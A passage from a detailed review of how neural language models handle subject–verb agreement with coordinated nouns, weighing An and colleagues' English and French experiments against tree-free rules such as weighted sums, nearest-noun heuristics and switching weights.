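"Plural" here means that the average plural expectation was significantly above zero. After two singular nouns joined by "and", only the Wikipedia model preferred the plural. But it also preferred the plural after "the doors or the window", where people more often choose the singular, so none of the five models matched human preferences throughout. More training text did not reliably help. The One Billion Word model was trained on about nine times as much text as the Wikipedia model but did worse with "and".

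The French models did much better with "et". They preferred the plural for every combination, except that the small LSTM showed no such preference after two singulars. However, they behaved almost the same with "ou". The only difference was that the frWaC model expected a plural less strongly with "ou" when the noun next to the verb was singular. French allows a singular or plural verb after two singulars joined by "ou", so a plural there isn't an error. But the similarity suggests that most of the French models had learned to expect a plural after any two joined nouns, without distinguishing much between "et" and "ou".

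These results are already evidence against an unordered count. "The door and the windows" and "the doors and the window" each contain one plural noun, so a count would treat them alike, but three of the English models preferred the plural only after the first phrase. The nearest-noun rule would explain that contrast, but not why the ActionLSTM and the Wikipedia model preferred the plural after "the doors and the window". Under that rule, the first noun should have no effect, yet plural expectation varied with the number of plural nouns in all the models.

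The remaining possibility is a weighted sum. An and colleagues conclude that the models seem to add up the nouns' grammatical numbers on a log-probability scale, with less weight on the earlier noun. They infer this from the pattern of the averages, and they report neither fitted weights nor a test of whether the two nouns' effects are independent. The results look like a weighted sum, but it's less safe to say that the models compute one.

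The sum does need a separate constant for each joining word. The Wikipedia model preferred the plural after "the door and the window" and the singular after "the door or the window", although the nouns and their positions are the same. Its preferences are consistent with a sum in which

$$
w_2 - w_1 < k_{\text{or}} < w_1 + w_2 < k_{\text{and}}
$$

The left-hand inequality predicts the plural after "the doors or the window", and the others predict the singular after two nouns joined by "or" and the plural after two joined by "and". Under the structural hypothesis, the joining word also helps determine the phrase's number, so the effect of "and" doesn't decide between the hypotheses. In a bag of features, "and" would be one more item that favors the plural, and it would do so just as strongly when it joins two clauses.

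The models trained on the Penn Treebank did surprisingly badly with two singulars. An and colleagues counted 220 subjects in that corpus with two singular nouns joined by "and", more than the other three combinations together, and 213 of them have a plural verb. A model that reproduced these frequencies would have a plural expectation of 4.9 bits. The models probably did badly because the corpus has only 370 subjects with "and" in about a million words, whereas subjects with a single noun are everywhere, and from those a model learns to use a singular verb right after a singular noun. The French Treebank has 489 subjects with "et" in half as much text, which may be one reason why the French models did better. The Penn Treebank has only nine subjects with "or", so the models trained on it must have based their preferences for "or" almost entirely on other kinds of sentences.

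*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) looks more directly at how the Wikipedia model combines words. Its method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, which equals plural expectation up to a factor of $\ln 2$. It then works backward through the network, dividing this difference among the inputs at each step in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs add 6 and 4 to a unit, they receive 60% and 40% of that unit's share. Each word ends up with a positive or negative score, and these scores sum to the original difference minus the share assigned to the network's bias terms.

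Three of the findings bear on the weighted sum:

- When the model chose the wrong verb, the scores of the subject and of the other noun were usually close in size. If the nouns differ in number, such contributions nearly cancel.
- "And" tended to push toward the plural even when the right verb was singular. Hao saw this in sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", where "and" joins two verb phrases and the subject is singular.
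- The balance between the nouns changed with the construction. The model got 84% of verbs right in sentences like "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs", where the first noun is the subject, and 96% in sentences like "The mechanic said the manager laughs", where the second one is.

The "and" result looks like the constant $k$, and a bag of features would predict it, since "and" favored the plural where there was no coordinated noun phrase. But no fixed pair of weights can explain both accuracies in the last point. A sum that favors the second noun, as the coordination results require, would be wrong whenever the surgeon and the ministers differ in number. So the Wikipedia model must adjust its weights to the words around the nouns, which a switching rule could do without a tree.

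Layer-wise relevance propagation divides any network's output into a sum, however the network computed it, so we can infer little about the network from the fact that the scores add up. We can learn more from how the shares change from one construction to another. Hao did not test coordinated subjects, so we don't know how much credit "door", "and" and "window" would each receive.

### Word order near the verb and far from it

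An unordered count would be the natural default if LSTMs ignored word order. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much order matters in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained three-layer LSTM language models on the Penn Treebank and on a 2.1-million-token set of Wikipedia articles. At test time, they altered the earlier text given to the models and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

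Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words within a 20-token stretch. This made predictions considerably worse if the stretch was right before the word to predict. It made very little difference beyond the most recent 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. When they instead scrambled everything beyond a certain point, the effect vanished once that point was about 50 tokens back. Replacing those distant words with random text still made the predictions worse. So the models were using the distant words, but only as a bag of words that roughly indicated the topic.

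The insensitivity to order beyond 50 tokens gives no support to an unordered count in the test sentences about doors and windows, because they are far too short. Eight words come before the verb in "I think that the door and the window are", and seven in "I fixed the door and the window is", all within the 20 tokens in which order matters. Sensitivity to the order of nearby words gives little support to the structural hypothesis either, because a weighted sum and the nearest-noun rule also depend on order.

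The models never saw shuffled text in training, so some of the harm from shuffling at test time may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their measurements as upper limits. The objection affects the results for nearby words more than those for distant ones, because shuffling the distant words did no harm.

Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, avoided the problem by training with shuffled words from the start. Their LSTM was a parser, which read the whole sentence in both directions before producing its tree. They kept a window of words in order around each point in the sentence and shuffled the rest. Accuracy dropped even when the window was moderately large, so the order of distant words was useful to this parser. An LSTM can thus use word order across a whole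 sentence if its task requires it, though this parser learned from annotated trees and a language model does not.

The 50-token limit doesn't hold for newer models. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained transformers on scrambled text and found that order mattered even hundreds of tokens away. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, compared intact with shuffled context in two larger transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The benefit per token of intact word order roughly halved each time the distance doubled, and was still measurable near 1,000 tokens.

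All of these studies average over every kind of word, which makes them a poor guide to agreement. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. When the order of the seven tokens just before the next word was hidden, GPT-2 lost only about 2% in accuracy. The loss was small because the words usually reveal their order. The true order was the most probable of all 5,040 arrangements 83% of the time. Most of the order of the seven words in "I fixed the doors and the window" would be just as easy to recover. But "I fixed the window and the doors" is equally good English, and if "and" begins a new clause, the next verb must be "is" after "the window" and "are" after "the doors".

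## The same words under two sentence structures

In the simple sentences, the coordinated nouns came first and were always the subject, so a model never had to determine whether they formed a phrase. An and colleagues put one of two openings before the nouns in their next experiment, which they call complex coordination. In the control condition, the opening is "I think that", and the two nouns together are the subject of the next verb. In the critical condition, the opening is "I fixed", and only the second noun can be the subject.

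Both conditions use "and" but not "or". With each noun either singular or plural, there are eight beginnings:

| Control condition | Grammatical verb | Critical condition | Grammatical verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| I think that the doors and the windows ... | are | I fixed the doors and the windows ... | are |
| I think that the door and the windows ... | are | I fixed the door and the windows ... | are |
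| I think that the doors and the window ... | are | I fixed the doors and the window ... | is |
| I think that the door and the window ... | are | I fixed the door and the window ... | is |

All four control sentences need "are" because "think that" requires a complete clause after it. If "the window" alone were the subject of "is", "the door" would have no verb, and the incomplete "I think that the door" can't be joined to another clause with "and". The singular would be possible only if both nouns referred to the same thing. The English nouns come from Keung and Staub's experiments, and Keung chose pairs that make this very unlikely, such as "gun" and "sword" or "entrance" and "exit". Each noun also has its own "the", which discourages that reading. Keung left out mass nouns because people more readily treat "the wind and rain" as a single thing.

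In the critical sentences, the verb has to agree with the second noun alone. "Are" is correct in "I fixed the door and the windows are still broken" but not in "I fixed the doors and the window are", where the plural noun "doors" is the object of "fixed".

The choice of "fixed" matters because some English verbs would have allowed either a singular or a plural verb to follow. "Saw", for instance, can take a clause without "that", so "The woman saw the boy and the dog" can continue with "was falling", which describes only the dog, or "were falling", which describes both the boy and the dog. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) later used this ambiguity on purpose. It doesn't arise in French because speakers can't drop "que" ("that") before such a clause.

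The reading studies suggest that people don't especially expect a new subject after "and" in the critical sentences. In *Processing coordinated structures in context*, Dutch students completed fragments such as "The model embraced the designer and ...". They mostly (86%) continued with another verb for the same subject, as in "and left the party". An and colleagues' sentences have "the" after "and", which rules out that continuation but still allows the reading in which the speaker fixed both things.

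### Which sentences separate the accounts

None of the three rules from the previous section depends on the opening, so each has one column in the table below. As before, $k$ is the constant preference for the plural, and $w$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on the nouns.

| Nouns | Structural hypothesis, control | Structural hypothesis, critical | Nearest-noun rule, both | Unordered count, both | Weighted sum, both |
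|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doors and the windows | are | are | are | are | are |
| the door and the windows | are | are | are | are | are |
| the doors and the window | are | is | is | are | "are" if $k > w_2 - w_1$, otherwise "is" |
| the door and the window | are | is | is | "are" if $k > 2w$, otherwise "is" | "are" if $k > w_1 + w_2$, otherwise "is" |

(The entries for the two sums rely on a result from the simple sentences, where all nine models preferred the plural after "the door and the windows". For an unordered count, this means that $k$ is positive, and the count then has to predict "are" after "the doors and the window" as well.)

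Since every account predicts "are" after a plural second noun, the evidence has to come from the sentences with a singular one. To get both of those right in the control condition, a weighted sum needs

$$
k > w_1 + w_2
$$

and to get both right in the critical condition it needs

$$
k < w_2 - w_1
$$

The two requirements can't both be met, because $w_1$ is positive. The sum that fits the answers of Keung's participants meets the first requirement, so it would also produce "are" after "I fixed the door and the window".

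The argument holds for any rule, additive or not, whose output depends only on whether each noun is singular or plural, the order of the nouns and the word between them. Such a rule gives "the door and the window" one value, which can't be both positive and negative, so it can't describe a model that prefers "are" after one opening and "is" after the other. Detecting this reversal doesn't require estimating any weights.

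Either condition alone is weak evidence that a model represents coordination structure. The nearest-noun rule gets all four critical sentences right, and a model that predicts a plural after any two joined nouns gets all four control sentences right. Together, the conditions test whether the same model changes its preference when the opening changes.

An and colleagues state the prediction for a simple strategy slightly differently. They expected either no difference among the four critical sentences or the same behavior as in the control condition. Strictly, ignoring the opening implies only that a model behaves the same way in both conditions. A model that always expects a plural after two nouns would show no difference among the critical sentences, but it would show none among the control sentences either.

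They predicted that a model sensitive to the opening would show a contrast in the critical condition based only on the number of the second noun. The same contrast follows from the structural hypothesis.

In both conditions, the last five words before the verb are the same ("the door and the window"). An LSTM's prediction depends on these words and on its state just before them. If its predictions differ between the conditions, those earlier states must have differed too, and some trace of "think that" or "fixed" must have survived five updates. The trace could be a record of an open clause or something much cruder.

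### The English results

All five English models preferred the plural in both conditions when the second noun was plural. (As before, a preference means that the average plural expectation is significantly above or below zero.)

After "I think that the door and the window", only two of the five models preferred the plural, slightly better than in the simple sentences, where only the Wikipedia model did. An and colleagues single out the One Billion Word model as behaving more like people when the coordinated phrase is inside an embedded clause. They suggest that this model, which has many hidden units, may use the word "that" to form firmer expectations. They give no separate count for "the doors and the window", but they describe the control results as similar to those for the simple sentences, where the ActionLSTM and the Wikipedia model preferred the plural.

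In the critical condition, all five models correctly preferred the singular after both "the doors and the window" and "the door and the window", even the LSTM that had seen only a million words. But the nearest-noun rule also predicts the singular in both cases. In the control condition, three of the five models did not choose the correct plural after two singular nouns, where the rule predicts a singular. If the small LSTM and the RNNG behaved after "I think that" as they had in the simple sentences, they each chose the right verb in six of the eight cases, no more than the rule gets right.

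The sizes of the values are better evidence against the rule for these models. A rule that ignores the opening predicts the same number of bits in both conditions, but An and colleagues call the critical results "strikingly different" from the control results. Their charts are marked from 0 to 15 bits for the control condition and from −10 to 10 for the critical condition, which suggests that no model strongly preferred the singular in the control condition, while at least some did in the critical condition.

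So the opening probably affected all the English models, but for three of them the result is much weaker than a change in the preferred verb. A model that moves from roughly no preference to a clear preference for "is" has responded to "fixed" in some way. But that shift doesn't show that the model can treat "the door and the window" as a plural subject, which is half of what the structural hypothesis requires.

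### The French results

In the control condition, three of the four French models preferred the plural for all four combinations of nouns: the LSTM trained on the frWaC web corpus, the ActionLSTM and the RNNG. The small LSTM trained on the French Treebank was the exception, as it had been in the simple sentences, where it didn't prefer the plural after two singular nouns.

In the critical condition, the three successful models preferred the singular whenever the second noun was singular. The small LSTM preferred the singular after two singular nouns, but not after a plural noun followed by a singular one. The table gives the main test results.

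| Models | Control: singular + singular | Critical: plural + singular | Critical: singular + singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all five | plural in two models | singular in all five | singular in all five |
| French LSTM (frWaC) | plural | singular | singular |
| French ActionLSTM | plural | singular | singular |
| French RNNG | plural | singular | singular |
| French LSTM (French Treebank) | no plural preference | no singular preference | singular |

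Three of the four French models therefore chose the right verb in all eight cases, compared with at most two of the five English models.

The French results are clearer evidence mainly because the preferred verb changes. In the control condition, these three models preferred a plural verb right after a singular noun, which the nearest-noun rule can't explain. The results on simple sentences had suggested that the French models might have learned only to predict a plural verb after any two joined nouns. The critical condition rules this out, because the same models preferred a singular verb after two nouns joined by "et".

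There is also a statistical reason. If a model's average is significantly above zero in one condition and significantly below zero in the other, the two 95% confidence intervals are on opposite sides of zero and can't overlap. For three of the English models, we know only that the average was not significantly above zero in the control condition and was significantly below zero in the critical condition, which doesn't guarantee that the conditions differ. For example, a control average of −0.5 bits with an interval from −1.5 to 0.5 and a critical average of −1.5 bits with an interval from −2.5 to −0.5 would fit this description, even though the intervals overlap. An item-by-item comparison would show whether the two conditions differ, but An and colleagues don't report one.

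The French wording may make the result a little stronger. An and colleagues print French examples of these two conditions only for the gender test, on which most of the models did poorly. Those examples open with "Je croyais que" ("I thought that") and "Nous avons accepté" ("We have accepted"). If the number sentences open similarly, the critical ones start with a plural subject and a plural verb. Any leftover influence of those words should favor another plural, but the models shifted away from the plural.

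Two of the three successful French models, the ActionLSTM and the RNNG, learned from annotated parses, so they are weak evidence about what an LSTM can learn from plain text. The frWaC model was trained without parses and is the clearest case in this experiment of a plain LSTM language model that changes its preferred verb form with the sentence structure. The Wikipedia model is probably an English counterpart. It preferred the plural for all four combinations in the simple sentences, and presumably did so after "I think that" as well.

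The small French LSTM behaved more like a weighted sum. In the critical condition, it clearly preferred the singular after two singular nouns but not when the first noun was plural. The first noun still seemed to bias the model toward a plural verb, even though that noun was the object of an earlier verb. This model learned from only half a million tokens, but the French ActionLSTM and RNNG learned from the same corpus and passed. Having the parses may have helped them here, although An and colleagues see "no obvious advantage" for such models across their experiments.

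### Averages, items and error bars

An and colleagues report these results as bar charts with 95% confidence intervals, and the text gives only which averages are significantly positive or negative. Others can rerun the tests with the published materials and code, but the paper has no table of values, so several things remain uncertain.

The effect of the first noun in the critical condition matters most. The structural hypothesis predicts no effect, so "the doors and the window" should give the same plural expectation as "the door and the window". An and colleagues report that both averages are negative, but they do not report that they are equal. A model could average −1 bit in one case and −6 in the other and still pass the test as they describe it, even though whether the first noun was singular or plural affected the model's expectations for a verb unrelated to that noun.

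A significant average also doesn't mean a model got nearly every sentence right. Suppose the plural expectation averages −2 bits over 37 items, with a standard deviation of 4 bits. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.3 bits around the average, so the average is significantly negative. But if the values are normally distributed, the model prefers the wrong verb in about 31% of the items, or 11 of the 37. Accuracy figures for individual items would rule this out, but the paper doesn't give them.

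The number of French items is also unclear. The control condition has 37 items in English and 24 in French, the same as for the simple sentences. For the critical condition, An and colleagues write that they created 37 items in both languages, although the French gender version again has 24. If the 37 is a mistake, it matters little, since with 24 items the interval in the example above would extend about 1.6 bits instead of 1.3. If it is correct, at least 13 of the French critical items have no counterpart in the control condition, so the French comparison isn't fully matched.

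Finally, the intervals reflect variation across sentences, not across networks, because each of the nine models is a single trained network. Training the frWaC model again from different starting weights might give a somewhat different result. This is a real limitation because only one of the experiment's three clearest successes is a plain LSTM.

These results also come from models from 2019 or earlier. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), all the transformers tested showed the ordinary agreement effect in their surprisals, but the grammatical subjects in that study had prepositional modifiers and no coordinated nouns.

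### What An and colleagues conclude

An and colleagues draw conclusions of different strengths from the change between the conditions. The most cautious is that the results are inconsistent with a bag of features "that is insensitive to local syntactic context". For the three French models that passed every case and the two English models that preferred the plural after two singulars in the control condition, this follows directly from the argument about reversed preferences. For the other models, the conclusion depends on how far the values moved.

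An and colleagues also conclude that the models can interpret the same string in two ways. The nouns can form a coordinated noun phrase, or the first can be an object and the second the subject of what they call a "coordinated VP" (in effect a new clause, since it has its own subject). Their discussion extends this conclusion to all the models tested and says the two interpretations correspond to "two different tree-structural descriptions". That gives too much credit to the English models that never preferred a plural verb after two singular nouns. These models gave the right verb for the clause reading, but there is little sign that they also represented the noun-phrase reading.

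An and colleagues maintain their earlier finding that the models seem to add up the grammatical numbers of the nouns. In their summary, the models use a linear combination that is "highly regular and even sensitive to local syntactic context" but still differs from human behavior. The two findings are compatible if the sentence's opening changes how much weight each noun gets. In the control condition, both nouns and the word "and" would contribute to the plural prediction, while after "fixed" the second noun would determine the prediction almost alone.

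The paper's strongest claim is that the models are "building up CoordNP representations on the fly", where "CoordNP" means a coordinated noun phrase. Changing the verb doesn't establish this, because a model could also change the weights whenever it meets a verb like "fixed", without grouping any words into a phrase.

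## Does the experiment exclude rules that use no tree?

If a model prefers "are" after "I think that the door and the window" and "is" after "I fixed the door and the window", its choice can't depend on the nouns alone. It takes a further argument to conclude that the model assigns the nouns two different trees. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. The words "the door and the window" are the same after both openings.
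2. A bag of features uses only the nouns, their order and the word that joins them, so it must give the same plural expectation after both openings.
3. The models' plural expectations differ between the openings.
4. Therefore the models are not using a bag of features.
5. The best explanation of the difference is that the models assign the words one tree after "I think that" and another after "I fixed".
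6. Therefore the models assign two trees.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. Step 5 does not follow from them, because ruling out one rule that uses no tree leaves many others. An and colleagues go from step 4 to step 6 in consecutive sentences, and the bag of features is the only alternative they consider.

### What else differs between the sentences

The last five words before the verb are the same, but the full strings differ in two ways. One has "think" where the other has "fixed", and only the first has "that". (There is also a small difference in form. "Think" is what plural subjects take, as in "they think", while "fixed" has no number. A model that counts plural-looking words could get a slight push toward "are" from "think".)

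The word "that" is a plausible cue, as An and colleagues suggest for the One Billion Word model. But it can't be the main cause in the Wikipedia model or the three successful French models, because those models also preferred the plural in simple sentences such as "The door and the window are". In those models, two nouns joined by "and" produce a plural preference by default, and something about the "fixed" opening removes it.

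The claim that a bag of features must give the same answer twice holds only if the bag leaves out the opening. A weighted sum could include it. Suppose that "and" adds 5 bits to the plural expectation, "fixed" subtracts 5 bits, and the nouns keep the invented weights from before, with $a$ and $b$ equal to +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one:

| Nouns | After "I think that": 5 + 1.5a + 3b | After "I fixed": 0 + 1.5a + 3b |
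|---|---|---|
| the doors and the windows | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| the door and the windows | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| the doors and the window | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| the door and the window | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Even a purely additive rule gets all eight signs right if it counts the words of the opening, so the signs alone don't exclude such a rule.

I doubt this particular sum describes the successful models, because it would make strange mistakes elsewhere. For the prefix "After I fixed it, the windows", it gives 3 − 5 = −2 bits, which favors "is" right after a plural subject. In the critical condition, changing the first noun from "door" to "doors" also adds 3 bits, although the structural hypothesis predicts no effect.

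In the control condition of the French gender test, the LSTM trained on the frWaC web corpus had no significant gender preference when the two nouns differed in gender. In the critical condition, its results for the same mixed pairs were like those for pairs in which both nouns had the second noun's gender. The first noun's influence seems to have nearly disappeared, which a sum with fixed weights can't reproduce. At least in that model, the opening probably changes how much each noun counts.

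### A rule that switches its weights

A switching rule does exactly this without a tree. It keeps one set of weights for use after "think that" and another for use after "fixed":

| Nouns | After "I think that": 2 + 1.5a + 3b | After "I fixed": 0 + 0a + 4b |
|---|---|---|
| the doors and the windows | 6.5 | 4 |
| the door and the windows | 3.5 | 4 |
| the doors and the window | 0.5 | −4 |
| the door and the window | −2.5 | −4 |

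With the second set of weights, the rule ignores the first noun, so it gives the same results on the critical sentences as the structural hypothesis. With the first set, the rule gets one control sentence wrong, the one with two singular nouns. Raising the constant from 2 to 5 would correct that error, and the rule would then match the French models that got all eight cases right.

In the uncorrected version, the value for "the door and the window" changes size but not sign. It goes from −2.5 to −4, so the rule prefers "is" both times. Three of the English models may behave roughly this way, and two trees would explain more behavior than these models show.

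An LSTM could implement the switch with very little machinery. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, $m$, is close to 1 after a verb like "fixed" and close to 0 after "that". Let $u$ be 1 when the current word is "and" and 0 otherwise, and suppose the forget gate for the entry that stores number is

$$
f = \sigma(12 - 8u - 8m)
$$

The gate drops to 0.02 when the current word is "and" and the marker is on. Otherwise it stays at 0.98 or above. "And" would therefore erase the number of "door" after "fixed" and preserve it after "that". The network has to store one fact about the opening for a few words, but it doesn't have to record which words form a phrase.

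### How general the switch would have to be

One reply is that a switch like this works only for the sentences it was designed for. Consider "The men who fixed the door and the window are tired". The last verb before "and" is "fixed", so the rule makes the next verb agree with "window" and predicts "is". To predict "are", the rule would have to take into account that "fixed" belongs to a relative clause, that both nouns are objects inside that clause, and that "the men" still lacks a verb. Each such repair adds another part of what a grammar would provide. A switch that handled every verb and every kind of clause would have to track which clauses are open and which subjects still lack a verb, so there would be little difference between it and a rule that uses a tree.

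I find this reply convincing about a fully general switch, but the experiment doesn't test for one. It uses only two openings, which a model can distinguish with one marker. How general the switch must be before we should say that a model "represents" a tree depends partly on what we mean by "represents". How far the switch extends is a factual question, and there is some evidence about it.

Success on nonsense sentences shows that agreement doesn't depend only on familiar word combinations. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) concludes from this that the networks "must extract syntactic rules at a rather abstract level", but a rule can be abstract without involving a tree. For example, the rule "after a verb that takes an object, match the last noun" applies to a whole class of verbs, even in nonsense sentences.

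In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) show how to test whether a rule extends beyond memorized cases. They trained the transformer BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they knew which subjects and verbs had occurred together in training. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% for subject–verb pairs that had occurred in training and 17.6% for pairs that hadn't. A learner that only memorized pairs would be wrong half the time on the unseen ones. But BERT chose the wrong verb form 62.5% of the time when that form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, compared with 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly applies the agreement rule correctly but has trouble classifying rare words and overcoming strong frequency differences.

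The same method could test coordination, using object-taking verbs that never come before a coordinated new clause in the training text. If the model still preferred "is" after "the window", a memorized fact about "fixed" would no longer explain the result, although a rule covering the whole class of object-taking verbs still could.

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) also found evidence, in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, that two of the same English LSTMs keep track of clauses. They gave the Wikipedia and One Billion Word models 23 sets of sentences based on "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office". The word "as" makes the first clause subordinate, so a main clause has to follow. In both models, "as" made the main clause less surprising and an ending after "textbook" more surprising. The effect of "as" thus lasted across a whole clause. However, a marker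 that "as" turns on and the main clause turns off would produce the same result.

Nested clauses are harder to explain this way, because a model must keep track of more than one unfinished clause. Futrell and colleagues had the two models complete 20 beginnings such as "The author who the editor", which needs two more verb phrases, and versions with a second relative clause inside the first, which need three. The models usually produced enough verb phrases, with the right number agreement, for one relative clause, but neither did so reliably for two. People succeed nearly 100% of the time with one and only about 40–60% with two, so failing at double nesting doesn't prove that a model lacks a grammar. The results suggest that the models keep a shallow record of open clauses, which is more than the one-marker switch requires but less than a full parser has.

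*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), a newer study on transformers, suggests that the choice between syntax and surface cues may be too simple. Hanna and Mueller used sentences that differ only in a verb, much like the two openings here. In "The guitarist wrote the song", the song must be an object. In "The guitarist said the song", it must be the subject of a new clause, as in "said the song was too long". With "knew", it could be either. Pythia-70m, a small transformer, shifted its probabilities between a full stop and "was" in the expected directions.

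To find out why, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that are often easier to interpret. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the prediction. Some influential features responded to subjects of embedded clauses or to object nouns. Others responded to particular words, such as "the", or reflected heuristics with no syntactic relevance. Features for both readings could be active at once. The 155 features they found for the "knew" type of sentence don't reproduce the model's full behavior, scoring 0.20 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, so much of the mechanism is still unknown. But the study does show syntactic features and surface cues jointly determining one model's response to different verbs. An LSTM's response to "fixed" could also depend on both.

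### Baselines that have no syntax

Another way to check whether a model's behavior shows that it represents syntax is to give the same test to a model that can't. If that model passes, passing is poor evidence of syntactic representation. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) applied this check to a 2019 study by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen and found that non-syntactic models also passed.

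The 2019 study adapted the idea of priming from psychology. After people read a sentence with a certain structure, they find further sentences with that structure less surprising. Prasad and colleagues trained 75 LSTM language models on Wikipedia text, then briefly trained each one further on 20 sentences of a single type and measured how much its surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. There were seven types:

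- Five had relative clauses of different kinds, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers".
- Two had coordination and used similar vocabulary.

Prasad and colleagues kept word overlap between the training and test sentences low. Surprisal fell more when the test sentences were of the same type as the training sentences, and training on one kind of relative clause helped more with other relative clauses than with coordination. The researchers took these results as evidence that the LSTMs represented abstract syntactic properties of the sentences.

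Kodner and Gupta suspected two other causes and built a baseline for each. First, sentences of one type share short word sequences (the first example above contains "that the" and the second doesn't). Second, because all the sentences had to make sense, the words that fit one type may have tended to occur in similar contexts in the training text.

The first was an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short sequences. This one used sequences of up to four words, so each prediction depended on at most the three preceding words. Twenty copies were trained on separate portions of a smaller Wikipedia collection. The same-type advantage appeared for six of the seven types, was significant for five, and reversed for one kind of relative clause. The n-gram models also distinguished coordination from relative clauses after adapting to coordination, but not after adapting to relative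 clauses.

For the second baseline, Kodner and Gupta adapted the original LSTMs to sentences with the words in random order, then tested them on intact sentences. Scrambling destroys the syntax of the adaptation sentences but keeps their vocabulary. Again six of the seven types showed a same-type advantage. The advantage was clearest for the kind of relative clause on which the n-gram models had shown the opposite effect. These LSTMs also distinguished relative clauses from coordination after adapting to relative clauses, but showed the reverse of the expected effect after adapting to coordination. So each baseline tended to succeed where the other failed.

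The effects in both baselines were smaller than in the original study, and the n-gram effects were about a tenth the size of the scrambled LSTMs'. Kodner and Gupta reply that the baselines still meet the original study's criterion, which required surprisal to fall more for the same type but set no minimum difference. They propose that short sequences and similar words together account for the full effect. That is plausible, but they didn't build a model with both sources of information and no syntax, so the remaining difference could still be due to syntax. They did show that the 2019 result can't settle whether the LSTMs used syntax.

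An and colleagues reported no n-gram or scrambled baseline, but an ordinary n-gram model wouldn't have undermined their result. "That" and "fixed" are both six words back from the verb, counting "window" as the first. A model using sequences of up to six words predicts the verb from only the last five words, which are identical in the two conditions, so it must give the same plural expectation after both openings. A model would need sequences of at least seven words to respond to the difference, and it would almost never have seen the exact sequence in training. In this respect the coordination test is better designed than the priming test.

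One more informative baseline would be to give the trained LSTM the words of each beginning in random order and compare "is" with "are" at the end. If the preference still changed between the sentences containing "think that" and those containing "fixed", the presence of those words would be enough to cause the change. Another useful comparison would be an additive model with one weight for each word in the beginning, fitted to the LSTM's own values. If this model fitted well, there would be no need to suppose that the LSTM was switching weights, let alone using trees.

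### Surface heuristics in later agreement studies

Later studies of agreement gave more reason for caution about LSTMs in particular. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, looked at a French construction in which a past participle agrees with an earlier object. In "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the offers that the director has accepted"), "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is. They extracted 68,497 such sentences from books and tested four rules that use no syntax:

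| Rule: the participle agrees with ... | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the first noun | 69.5% |
| the last noun | 88.6% |
| the last word marked for number | 60.3% |
| the majority of number-marked words | 70.0% |

Their LSTMs got 80.8% right, less than the rule that simply uses the last noun. Transformers trained on the same Wikipedia text got 93.5%. The gap was much wider when Li and colleagues sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer:

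| Number of rules that give the right answer | LSTM | Transformer | LSTM, scrambled | Transformer, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% |

The last two columns give the results when the words before the participle were shuffled. On the hardest sentences, correct word order raised the transformers' accuracy by 41.5 percentage points but the LSTMs' by only 4.7, so the LSTMs gained little from structure there. Part of their trouble was a general preference for the singular, since they got 96.4% of singular participles right but only 51.6% of plural ones. The transformers also had more than twice as many parameters, so the gap in accuracy is weaker evidence about the two architectures than it appears.

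The LSTMs' errors might be due to the rarity of this kind of agreement in French text, but *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2022) found a similar pattern for ordinary subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. The study used 27,582 sentences and added a fifth rule, agreement with the noun before the nearest "que". The LSTMs got 94.3% right overall but were below chance on the hardest sentences, where the transformers were still mostly right.

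By this count, the coordination sentences vary a lot in difficulty. The last-noun rule is right for every critical sentence, so none of them belongs in the hardest group. The hard ones are the control sentences with two singular nouns. After "I think that the door and the window", the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number and most of the number-marked words all favor "is", but the correct verb is "are". The plain LSTM trained on frWaC passed these sentences, which is informative, though it may have used a rule that Li and colleagues had no reason to include, namely that two nouns joined by "et" take a plural. Their 2021 study left out coordinated objects because "les disques et les livres qu'il a achetés" ("the records and the books that he bought") is ambiguous about whether he bought the records.

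French articles are another surface cue. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) retrained the architecture of Gulordava and colleagues on French text and tested gender agreement across nouns of the other gender. Accuracy was 91% and 97% on two kinds of singular phrases but 86% and 92% on the corresponding plural ones. The study suggests that plural accuracy may be lower because the plural article "les" doesn't show gender, while "le" and "la" do. "Les" does show number, though, so in the French coordination sentences each noun's article also shows its number. This could be one reason the French models did better than the English ones, but it doesn't explain why their preference changed with the opening, because the articles were the same in both conditions.

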